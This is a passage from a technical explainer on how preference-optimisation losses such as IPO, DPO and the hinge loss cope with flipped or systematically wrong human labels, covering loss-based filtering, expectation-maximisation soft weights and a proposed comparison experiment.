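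IPO would need a different filter. Its squared loss is 4 at a margin of −1, where the policy contradicts the label, and also 4 at a margin of 3, where it agrees strongly. Dropping pairs with a high IPO loss would therefore discard some of the labels that the policy agrees with most strongly. Filtering by margin avoids this. The hinge loss is the same for all pairs with margins above 1, but this is a milder problem because a filter would keep those pairs anyway.

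#### Soft weights

A filter has to decide whether to keep a label or drop it. Expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for data with unobserved parts, assigns each label a probability of being correct. With an assumed flip rate of ε and a policy whose margin on the recorded label is z, that probability is

w = (1 − ε)σ(z) / [(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

The training step then holds w fixed and minimises w · f(z) + (1 − w) · f(−z), and the average of 1 − w becomes the new estimate of ε. The two steps alternate. With ε = 0.2, a label has w = 0.8 at z = 0 and w = 0.17 at z = −3.

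With the logistic loss, this procedure fits the exact flipped-label likelihood described in the section on corrections. With IPO's squared loss it is only a heuristic, because that loss isn't a likelihood. It replaces the target of 1 with 2w − 1. For the label at z = −3, the target becomes −0.67, so the loss no longer pushes the policy to reverse its strong preference against the label.

Soft weights fail in the same way as filters when the model has memorised a flip. If training has pushed a wrong label's margin to 3, the label still gets a weight of 0.99. ε is also hard to estimate, because a recorded share of 68% could come from a true preference of 80% with 20% flips or from one of 68% with none. The method can distinguish the two only because the model is limited in what it can express.

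Other methods use information besides the training loss. Im and Li mention a 2024 method by Kong and colleagues that compares the perplexities of the two responses to detect and correct suspect labels. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. Gao and colleagues tried filtering with a separate reward model, but according to Liang and colleagues, this did little against random label flips.

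### Random flips and errors with a pattern

Filtering is best suited to random label flips. The policy learns a rule from the correct labels, and the flipped labels have high losses because they contradict it. If annotators make the same error consistently, the policy learns it as part of the rule, so filtering can miss it.

Suppose that in 30% of pairs the worse response contains a web link that doesn't work, and annotators choose it 70% of the time. Wrong labels then make up 21% of the dataset, and correct labels on these pairs make up 9%. A policy trained on this data learns to favour links, so the correct labels on these pairs have a high loss. A filter that drops the fifth of the data with the highest loss would remove them first. If the dropped fifth included all of them and no wrong labels, the error rate would rise from 21% to 26%, and every remaining label on a pair with a link would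 be wrong. Soft weights would have a similar effect, and so would a loss such as the sigmoid, which gives little influence to labels that the policy contradicts.

The 2025 conference version of *ROPO* moves towards a harder test by adding four noise settings that Liang and colleagues describe as practical. They report that ROPO beat all its baselines in these settings as well as under random flips. However, they were testing their own method, as Chowdhury and colleagues were with robust DPO.

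The most useful missing experiment for choosing between IPO, the hinge loss and DPO would train all three for several epochs on chat-length responses, retune β or τ at each flip rate, and score the starting model too. One set of runs would flip labels at random, and another would flip them according to a feature of the text, such as length, at the same overall rate. IPO's equivalence between label flips and stronger regularisation applies only to random flips, so retuning τ should recover most of the lost performance in the random runs and much less when the flips depend on length.
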